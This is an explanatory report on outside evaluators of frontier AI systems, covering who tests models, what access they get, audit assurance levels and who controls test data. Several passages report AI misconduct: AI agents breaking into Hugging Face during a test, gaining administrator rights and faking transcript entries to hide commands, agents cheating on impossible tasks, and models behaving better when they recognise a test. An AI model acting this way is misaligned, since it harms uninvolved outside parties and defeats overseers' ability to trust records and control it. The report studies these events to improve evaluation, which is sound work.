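# Outside evaluators of frontier AI systems: access, reporting and accountability

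## Who tests frontier AI systems from outside, and on whose behalf?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The developers of these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do much of the safety testing themselves. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation that also tests the system or checks how the developer manages its risks.

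The case for outside testing is that self-testing has two weaknesses. A developer's staff will overlook things, especially in fields such as virology where they may have few experts. And a company that wants to launch soon has a motive to find its model safe enough. Brundage and colleagues make both points, and they have some evidence that outsiders help: government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. It is harder to say how often this happens, because most outside testing takes place under confidential contracts.

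### How a test runs

A test consists of tasks, such as a question about growing a virus or a simulated company network to break into. Each attempt by the model at one task is an evaluation run. The transcript is the record of what the model wrote and did during the run, including any visible reasoning. An evaluator could test early chatbots by sending a question and reading the reply. Current models use tools and work through many steps, so the evaluator also needs an evaluation environment, meaning the computers, network settings and software the model works in. OpenAI noted in May 2026 that this setup can change a system's performance, so two competent evaluators may get different scores from the same model.

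The principal is the party that the evaluator runs the test for and that must act on the result. This is usually the developer's leadership, but it can also be a board or a regulator.

A biology test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in that field, is an ordinary case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual process. OpenAI asks for a test of a model it has not yet released, and the evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI then provides an early version of the model. For biology it also provides a version with fewer safeguards, because testers learn little about what a model knows when it refuses to answer. SecureBio runs its questions (one set, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical laboratory problems), scores the answers and writes up the results. Before the evaluator can publish anything,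 OpenAI must review it for accuracy and confidential material and approve it. A summary goes into the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The evaluator may also publish a fuller report.

Evaluators can have much less time than this outline suggests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for testing Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. SecureBio got four, and cut the scope of its work. The public knows about the shortfall because SecureBio disclosed it. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted voluntarily, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

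### Four kinds of work

People use "evaluation" for jobs that have rather little in common.

Capability testing measures what a model can do, such as how long a task it can finish without help. Refusals get in the way because the evaluator wants to see the model's best performance. Adversarial testing of safeguards, often called red teaming, tests the refusals themselves. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers founded, describes this work as structured attempts to get past a model's safeguards with techniques that a malicious person might use. A failed attack may mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the tester lacked skill or time.

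Some tests fit neither description, because they measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave, such as whether it deceives its user or hides what it can do. A particular weakness of these tests is that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more hopeful, telling NPR that he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. He also said that results are hard to carry over from the test setting to other settings.

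An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. It examines the company as much as the model. An auditor might confirm a single claim, such as how much computing power was used in training, or examine whether the company follows its own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor to audits that could rule out serious deception. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and say that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not exist as of December 2025. One of the few examples they accept at that level is the nonprofit METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

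Outside evaluation can also be partial. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, its staff trained the model towards dangerous uses to see how bad the worst case would be. Few outside groups could have repeated that work. OpenAI instead had outside groups review its methods over several weeks, then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This review was narrower than an audit, but readers can see how OpenAI responded to the advice.

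Incident investigators rely mainly on whatever records survive. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the case at OpenAI's offices. They first had two days there, and further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Their report is valuable, but six days of access at the company's invitation is a weak basis for a complete account.

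### The evaluators

Three types of organisation do this work. The table lists the main ones.

| Evaluator | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) | Commercial firm | Tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Commercial firm | Tests models and their safeguards; Accenture also has an agreement to place evaluators inside Anthropic |
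| Vals AI | Commercial firm | Scores models on professional tasks, such as legal and financial work, and publishes rankings |
| METR | Research group | Measures how long a task models can complete alone, and reviews developers' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Research group | Tests whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions |
| Transluce | Research group | Investigates incidents and builds tools for analysing the behaviour of AI agents |
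| Redwood Research | Research group | Studies the risk that humans lose control of AI systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute | Tests models so that governments understand the risks |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government institute | Tests models before release under agreements with developers |

An evaluator's type suggests whom it works for. A commercial firm normally works for whoever hires it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) described a growing industry of contractors who test models on a developer's behalf. Sometimes the firm only adds staff or specialist knowledge to the developer's own team, which makes it more a supplier than a check on the developer. The research groups, most of them nonprofits, see themselves as working for the public, and METR takes no payment from AI companies apart from free or cheap use of their models.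 Government institutes work for their governments.

An evaluator's type only partly shows on whose behalf it works. Any evaluator of an unreleased model, even a well-intentioned nonprofit, needs access that only the developer can give. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers therefore largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays and what the public sees.

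### From the 2023 commitments to autumn 2026

OpenAI says it has used independent evaluators since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The first general promise came on 21 July of that year, when seven companies told the White House that they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, but nobody could enforce it. A year later, MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reported that Anthropic had tested Claude 3.5 with the UK institute before launch and had let METR make an initial exploration of the model. But Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that the companies were in effect writing their own exam.

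Governments had meanwhile built testing teams. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to the institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, early access to the company's next model. Outside results also began to appear in system cards. OpenAI's card for its late-2024 model o1 included results from Apollo Research's tests for scheming and METR's tests of autonomous work. In July 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of its o3 model had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests on each other's released models.

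Outside testing remained a specialist subject until the incidents of summer 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture. In the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for editorial control and disclosure of conflicts of interest, among other things. On 29 September six companies signed a White House document pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. In November OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the terms fell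 well short of Altman's promise.

The 2026 White House pledge is voluntary, like the 2023 one, but some legal requirements have begun to appear alongside it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an Illinois bill, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the bill.

### Who answers to whom

For outside evaluators, "accountability" covers three questions with different answers: who can demand an explanation from the evaluator, who must act on a finding, and who bears the consequences of an error.

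Outside evaluators mostly answer to whoever they have a contract with. The excerpts OpenAI published from its agreements treat both the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. OpenAI can expect a reply if it asks how a test was run, but a journalist or a customer who relied on the result generally cannot. Government institutes answer to ministers and legislatures. No public body licenses AI evaluators or can bar careless ones from practicing. Brundage and colleagues want to create one, modeled on the board that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States.

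Acting on a finding falls almost entirely to the developer, since nobody else can retrain the model or hold back its release. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to find out how often developers do act. They collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. Developers may still have acted on some of the 154, since a company can fix a fault without announcing it or without saying who found it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has made an unannounced fix, and I would not expect evaluators always to know either.

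The consequences of an error often fall on people who had no part in the test. Hugging Face had not agreed to be a target, and neither had the owners of the real systems that models from four developers reached in 2026 during tests involving Irregular. Unlike the developer, such people cannot question the evaluator or decide what to do about a finding.

The simplest full chain has six links. Authority runs down it, and information has to travel up:

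```
Public
  ↑  published findings; warnings to anyone affected
Regulator
  ↑  incident reports; full audit reports where required
Developer's board
  ↑  findings that bear on a release, and disputes over them
Developer's safety team
  ↑  results, limits of the test, anything unexpected
Evaluator
  ↑  transcripts, environment settings, anything unexpected
Subcontractor
```

Many tests have no subcontractor, and many never involve a regulator. Some information skips steps, as when a system card goes straight from the developer to the public. At each step, somebody chooses what to pass on. The subcontractor may know that a machine had an open internet connection, while the safety team may see only a score and the board may see a sentence saying that testing is complete. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report even where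 the public gets a version with confidential or hazardous material removed.

On 3 August 2026, the UK institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had in some cases gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber test. The test had started nine days earlier, on 25 July, but it is not clear from these dates when the institute first noticed. In its public account, OpenAI called for clearer processes for notifying others of incidents and escalating them. Three years after the first White House commitments, evaluators and developers were still working out who should report incidents to whom and how quickly.

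## What access do outside evaluators get, and how is it agreed?

Only the developer can give access to an unreleased model, so an evaluator has to agree terms with the developer before testing starts. The terms matter because "external testing" in a system card may mean a few days of questions or a month of work with the model's internals. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, found no shared international standard for such access. Their report came out of a taskforce that RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, ran with developers, evaluators and security specialists.

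### How the two sides set up a test

The developer chooses the evaluator. In the Frontier Model Forum's account, which gives the developers' side, companies decide when to bring in outsiders and how deep the assessment should go. They choose what they think will be most informative, given the model, its planned use and the assessor's qualifications. An evaluator must also show that it can protect sensitive material before it receives any. That is reasonable, but a small research group with good tests and a modest security budget may not meet the requirement.

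Next, the evaluator and the developer must both sign a confidentiality agreement. The developer has more bargaining power, because an evaluator that refuses the terms gets no model to test.

The scope depends on what the developer wants. If it wants someone to confirm its own tests, the evaluator works within the developer's design, either reviewing the methods or rerunning some of the tests. The Forum says evaluators usually rerun only tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold for dangerous capability. If the developer wants an open-ended assessment, the evaluator picks its own methods. The Forum suggests a light confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold. This is somewhat circular, because the developer's measurements will normally be what shows how far away the model is.

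The developer decides which version of the model to hand over. The options include checkpoints (copies saved during training), internal research models and versions adapted for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can correctly find the flagship product well controlled and miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may change considerably in the last 20 business days before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test a rather different model from the one the public gets. Even an unchanged model can behave differently once the company alters its standing instructions, its filters or the tools it can use.

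Whether the safeguards should be on depends on the kind of test. For capability testing, evaluators want the filters off and a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. For red teaming, they need the safeguards that the released model will have. Developers put less emphasis on helpful-only access than researchers do. The Forum says only that a version with limited safety training may be helpful for open-ended work, while Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions in the lowest of their three levels of access.

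The developer also decides how long evaluators have, usually with a release date in mind. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat a failed run. More time makes this possible, but it ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release.

Technical support gets less attention than it deserves. An evaluator needs enough computing power, permission to send many queries and somebody at the company who answers questions quickly. Without that help, it may struggle to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because a tool was broken. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a dedicated liaison, as companies in other industries do for outside assessments. The developer again decides how much help the evaluator gets.

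Access should end on a date set in the contract. Hurel and colleagues recommend login details that expire automatically, a checklist for closing the engagement and a search for dormant accounts. They worry that an intruder could use a forgotten account. But closing access makes it harder to check the evaluator's results later. Independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer ones have replaced it, and saved transcripts are no substitute for running the model again.

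### What each kind of access can show

Researchers usually distinguish three levels of model access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals or some ability to alter the model, and white-box access gives a full view of the internals. Access to documents and interviews is separate from model access, since a company can give a lot of one and little of the other.

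If a model writes a working cyberattack in a test, an evaluator with query-only access can conclude that the model is able to do so. Failure to write one is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt might have worked. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts at a question, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has roughly a 90% chance of never seeing it. Log-probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next piece of text, ease this problem by letting the evaluator estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it. They are a form of grey-box access, and many evaluators don't get them.

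**Visible reasoning.** Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps can help an evaluator tell whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability, refused, or was holding back. It cannot establish that the steps are a complete or faithful account of how the model reached its answer, so a chain of thought that looks innocent is weak evidence that the model behaved innocently.

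With **fine-tuning** access, the evaluator trains the model further on its own examples. If a little training brings out dangerous knowledge, the evaluator can conclude that safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do, and is especially relevant when customers can fine-tune the model too. The results are weak evidence of how the released product will behave for users who can't fine-tune it.

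White-box access gives an evaluator a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and its activations, the values it computes from them as it handles a particular input. The evaluator can then look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming, or alter its internal state to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods found harmful behaviour that queries had missed, but those experiments used models with public weights. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model. Examining a model's internals also can't show on its own that the finished product is safe, because the product's filters, tools and monitoring sit outside the model.

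**Documents and staff.** An evaluator can use release checklists, decision records and interviews to determine whether a company followed its own procedure for a given launch. The main limitation, which the Forum concedes, is that documents describe what a company meant to build and may not match how the system performs under stress. An evaluator who only reads documents also cannot find new ways to break a safeguard, and may never learn of a project that nobody mentions.

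These kinds of access can only partly replace one another. Log-probabilities can make up for a shortage of time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples to reach a firm estimate. But even a complete account of the training data won't make a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour) easy to find by querying the model. Thousands of pages of documents are also of little use to an evaluator that has only a week to read them.

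### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching standard in the Code |
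|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, visible reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Outline of training data, standing instructions, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, log-probabilities, responses of the filters | Tool settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
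| AL3 | Full activations and gradients (the signals that guide training), custom training methods, direct access to filters | Breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" methods |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, AL2 for a significant increase in capability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the result or when privacy technology makes deep access safe.

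The last column is Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code, which does not mention these levels. The Code defines "best practice" as what developers generally accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk, "the state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, and a third category as anything more advanced. Some of the matches between levels and standards are inferred. The Code requires developers to give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those versions' reasoning, when the outsiders monitor a model already on the market. Charnock and colleagues argue that the same must hold for the full risk assessment, because the security risks and costs are about the same. Their argument is sensible, but a developer's lawyer could dispute it. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, that they used only public information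 about access, and that meeting "best practice" or "the state of the art" does not guarantee compliance.

The authors consider AL2 clearly within reach because developers had already offered fine-tuning, sampling controls and log-probabilities in some form. AL2 includes no more information about training data than AL1 because they found no company that had disclosed more than that.

Papers already use the labels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt all three, but their table first lists a model's raw reasoning and standing instructions at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A developer that announced "AL1 access" could mean either version, so for now it would do better to list the access it gave.

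### How an assurance level differs

An access level describes what an evaluator could see and do, while an assurance level describes how much confidence the evaluator's conclusion deserves. Assurance depends on access, but also on time, method, independence, how much of the company the work covers and how far the evaluator had to take the company's word.

Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of a company's safety and security. The levels are most informative about what an audit at each level would miss.

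| Level | Length and typical access | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, visible reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
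| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access, governance records, interviews across the company | Negligence; favourable results that the company has picked out; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything relevant | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
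| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

An AAL-1 auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. The auditor could say much about undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3, where it would track how the company uses its computing power.

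The two scales share some vocabulary, but their numbers don't correspond. Typical AAL-1 access includes the model's raw scores for each possible next piece of text, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. AAL-4 requires inspectors who can visit data centres without warning, which goes beyond any of the access levels. An evaluator with full use of a model's internals for one week would have model access as deep as AL3 requires, but could say hardly anything about the rest of the company, so the overall assurance would be low.

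Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protecting trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible then.

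### What evaluators have received

Public evidence on what access evaluators get is patchy. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had no more access than the public. System cards often left out details of method, and some didn't name the outside evaluators. A few cases give some idea of what evaluators with more access received.

Anthropic's outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who drew on the company's system cards. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, later that year, they give a week in one place and "less than a week" in another, where they refer to Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo found that the model deceived people at a low rate, but was concerned that it may have recognised that it was being tested. Resolving that kind of doubt takes further experiments,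 which are hard to fit into a week.

In the one 2026 case with a known number of days, SecureBio had access to Astra for four business days, a fifth of the 20 that the Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators in the two Anthropic cases had about a quarter of that time at most. All three cases therefore fall short of AL1 on time, whatever else the developers provided. "Best practice" is a poor label for AL1 when leading developers have fallen so far short of it. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given evaluators more than 20 business days.

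Evaluators now get more information than they used to in some cases. In a 2025 evaluation, METR could read an OpenAI model's reasoning, and OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. But an evaluator relying on such an attestation has to trust the company's summary of its own tests, and OpenAI's would have been considerably stronger evidence if METR could have repeated a few of them.

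Government institutes have had some of the deepest access on record. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the safeguards worked, the scores the filters produced and the weaknesses already known. This let the testers target likely weak points without having to work out how the system was built. The assessors of OpenAI's o3 received the final launch candidates, which reduces the risk of testing the wrong version.

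These cases are too few to average. They also come from the companies that disclose the most, so the typical engagement may well be worse.

### The reasons developers give for limits

Developers have four main reasons for limiting access: somebody might steal the model, secrets might leak, a version without safeguards might do harm, and the work takes up staff time. The RUSI taskforce's framework is useful for testing these reasons because it matches each kind of access to particular security risks and proposes controls. It draws on 39 experts, and Google supported the project. The taskforce calls its risk ratings indicative, and some of the threats it lists are hypothetical.

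The case against handing over weights is strong, because anyone who copies them has the model. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when an evaluator can read a model's internals. They rate it as medium for plain queries, because a rival can train an imitation on a large number of the model's answers. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models through the ordinary customer interface. But that example somewhat weakens the case for restricting evaluators, who are few, known by name and under contract. The other theft case the taskforce cites is the indictment of a former Google employee. None of its examples involves an evaluator stealing a frontier model. This is only mild reassurance, because companies disclose few incidents and few evaluators have had deep access.

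An evaluator can study a model's internals without taking them away. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator run approved tools through a controlled interface, or invite the evaluator to work on site. Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that protects both the model and the evaluator's tests. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Fear of theft justifies controls on white-box access, and perhaps some delay while the tools mature, but it is a poor reason to refuse log-probabilities or a longer test. Log-probabilities can reveal something about a model's size and design, but Charnock and colleagues think existing technical and legal safeguards can deal with the risks of this level of access.

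The worry about leaks is better supported. In 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and somebody posted the model, including its weights, on a public file-sharing network. A contractor working for Anthropic left a publicly accessible folder containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning. Evaluators also accumulate material that would be useful to an attacker, such as lists of methods that defeat a safeguard. Hurel and colleagues rate evaluation data among the less risky kinds of access overall but give it a high risk rating for accidental exposure. Their remedies still let the evaluation go ahead, and are mostly standard computer security: sharing only what the test requires, logging each session, agreeing on storage rules and requiring prompt notice of any breach. Companies considering a merger use similar arrangements, with "clean teams" who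 may see confidential files but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict.

The framework addresses the complaint about staff time least, and it may make the problem worse. Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for every technical control. Nearly all the procedural and contractual controls are a joint responsibility, and none are left to the evaluator alone. The developer's staff therefore have to build the secure environment, review the queries and close the accounts. Standard terms would save some of the time now spent negotiating each contract. But the demand on staff time is mainly a question of cost, so a large developer can meet it by hiring people, whereas hiring wouldn't solve the problem of theft.

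Access to hazardous capabilities is harder to provide safely, because a helpful-only model will assist with a cyberattack if its user asks. A dishonest evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, could do real damage. The taskforce proposes vetting evaluators, giving the riskiest access only to some of them and requiring them to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. These are sound precautions against people, but the framework deliberately concentrates on human abuse and error and largely leaves aside the risk of a model misbehaving on its own. The main risks it lists for access to the test environment, including its network connections, are stolen credentials, access that outlasts the contract and attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

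It came out in May 2026. In the incidents that came to light that summer, the models themselves reached real systems during tests. Neither vetting the evaluator nor cancelling its password on time would have stopped them.

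## What data do evaluators hold after a test, and who controls it?

When a model does something unexpected in a test, people can only work out what happened from the data left behind. The score is a small part of those data, and the most informative part is usually the transcript, which records the model's output, the task instructions and whatever the model's tools returned. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that the UK institute increasingly analyses transcripts alongside scores, and that this has helped it guard against problems that would undermine its claims about what models can do.

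Most contracts are confidential, so the second column below shows who would normally hold each item given how tests run, though a contract may change that.

| Item | Usual holder | Who needs it | Harm if it leaks | Harm if it is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Evaluator; often the developer too | Evaluator, developer's safety team, investigators | Reveals test questions, and reasoning that a rival could train on | Nobody can check why the model passed or failed |
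| Network logs | Whoever runs the evaluation environment | Investigators; owners of any outside system the model reached | Gives an intruder a map of the test network | Contact with outside systems becomes hard to prove |
| Environment settings | Whoever runs the environment | Anyone repeating the test | Makes the test easier to recognise | Nobody can repeat the test or explain an odd result |
| Scores | Both | Developer's leadership, regulators, the public | Shows rivals how far the developer has got | Later models have nothing to be compared with |
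| Discovered weaknesses | Evaluator first, then the developer | Staff who can fix them | Gives attackers a guide to beating the safeguards | The fault may survive into the next model |
| Hazardous outputs | Both | A few specialists who judge how dangerous they are | Could help somebody build a weapon or mount an attack | Nobody can check the specialists' judgement |
| Strangers' data, after an accident | Whoever runs the environment; perhaps the developer, through transcripts | The owners, and investigators | Harms people who never agreed to the test | The owners may never learn what the model took |

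The data in the last row is the hardest to handle. If a test reaches real systems, the model could copy a real company's passwords. Every extra copy of the transcript would then expose that company further, but the transcript may also be the only record of what the model took. The evaluator should probably tell the company first, then seal one copy for investigators and delete the rest.

### Who controls the evidence

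Control depends largely on whose machines the test runs on.

| Where the test runs | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's machines | Read, copy, alter and delete everything, including the test questions | Read and copy what the developer allows; alter or delete only its own copies |
| Evaluator's machines, with the model on the developer's servers | Read and copy everything sent to and from the model; alter or delete its own copy | Read, copy, alter and delete its transcripts, network logs, settings and scores |
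| Jointly controlled secure environment | Read and copy only what both sides agreed to release; alter or delete records only under the agreed rules | The same |

Testing on the developer's premises protects best against theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer it for that reason in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, though they think legal and political obstacles make it hard to arrange across borders. But on-site testing leaves the developer with nearly all the evidence.

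The Hugging Face breach involved one of OpenAI's own tests, and the outsiders who investigated it relied on OpenAI for data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they could not search OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request datasets. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised. METR substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit.

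To look for gaps in the transcripts, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the board messages. Other evaluators could copy this check, but they would also need a second record to compare with the transcripts.

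The models could alter the evidence too. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some entries, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. METR found only small, obvious trials of this technique. The transcripts also lost other activity when the agents' computing environments reset. OpenAI also reported that agents had administrator rights on the system that held the message board by 19 July, but it didn't copy the board's contents until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages materially, but couldn't rule it out. A test of a capable agent should send its records somewhere the agent can't access, no matter who owns the machines.

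The model itself is also evidence. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks that investigators be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the breach, which was a reasonable precaution but meant that METR couldn't query it.

An evaluator that uses its own machines normally runs only the tasks, tools and scoring on them. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator reaches it through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes access through the developer's API as common practice. This access exposes the questions to the developer, since each one has to reach the model, but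 the evaluator can keep the answer key, the scoring code and the network logs to itself.

If both sides keep a copy of the transcripts, each can detect changes to the other's. The network logs have no second copy, so if the evaluator loses or deletes them, it may be impossible to show where the model's traffic went.

A jointly controlled environment is meant to stop either side from reading the other's secrets. It usually relies on a secure enclave, the sealed part of a computer described earlier. The technology is immature. In a 2024 demonstration by Andrew Trask and colleagues, the enclave could run only benchmark questions, and the evaluator had to see the model's architecture. Some proposals for shared access also give the developer more control than the name suggests. An earlier design by Trask and colleagues requires the developer to read and approve all the auditor's code. Even with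 a good enclave, whoever houses the machine can switch it off, so each side needs its own protected copy of the logs.

### Why each side keeps secrets

Evaluators hide their questions mainly because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, keep one set fully private and use a "semi-private" set for models they can reach only through a company's API. They acknowledge that the semi-private set, which was used to test OpenAI's o3, could leak because every puzzle passes through the company's servers.

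Hiding the scoring method matters too. If a developer knows that an evaluator will count only how many harmful requests a filter catches, it can get a perfect score by blocking every request. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and let the cars pollute more at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and controls the system throughout. Some test questions are also dangerous in themselves, particularly those about cyberattacks or other national security matters.

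Evaluators have a decent reason to show developers more. After METR (then part of an organisation called ARC) audited one of Anthropic's early models, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew.

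The argument for keeping tests secret is fairly convincing, but secrecy also makes bad tests harder to spot. The breach at Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test whose creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into by the intended route. METR found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's design was public, and fewer people would have been looking for the same fault in a secret test. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an accreditation body could check the quality of evaluators' work without publishing it. An easier compromise would be to show the developer the general method and a few sample questions, and keep the rest private.

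Developers have much more to keep secret than the weights. A better architecture (the internal design of a model) lets a company get the same performance from less computing power. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements halve the computing power needed about every eight months. Training data can be expensive to collect and may contain personal information. A company may also want to keep outsiders from finding evidence of copyright infringement in its data. Details of the safeguards would help people who want to get past them.

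A developer could also exploit vagueness about which version of a model it has provided, by submitting a cautious version for testing and selling a more useful one. Giving each version an arbitrary identification number would make this harder without revealing anything about the design, though the evaluator would still need some assurance that the number matched the model. Bucknall and colleagues sensibly list clearer version information among the first steps to take.

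Bucknall and colleagues call this a "mutual privacy" problem, because each side needs something that the other wants to hide. The developer wants to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping the model secure. It doesn't strictly need to see the test questions for this, but the easiest way to check is to watch the test, which reveals them.

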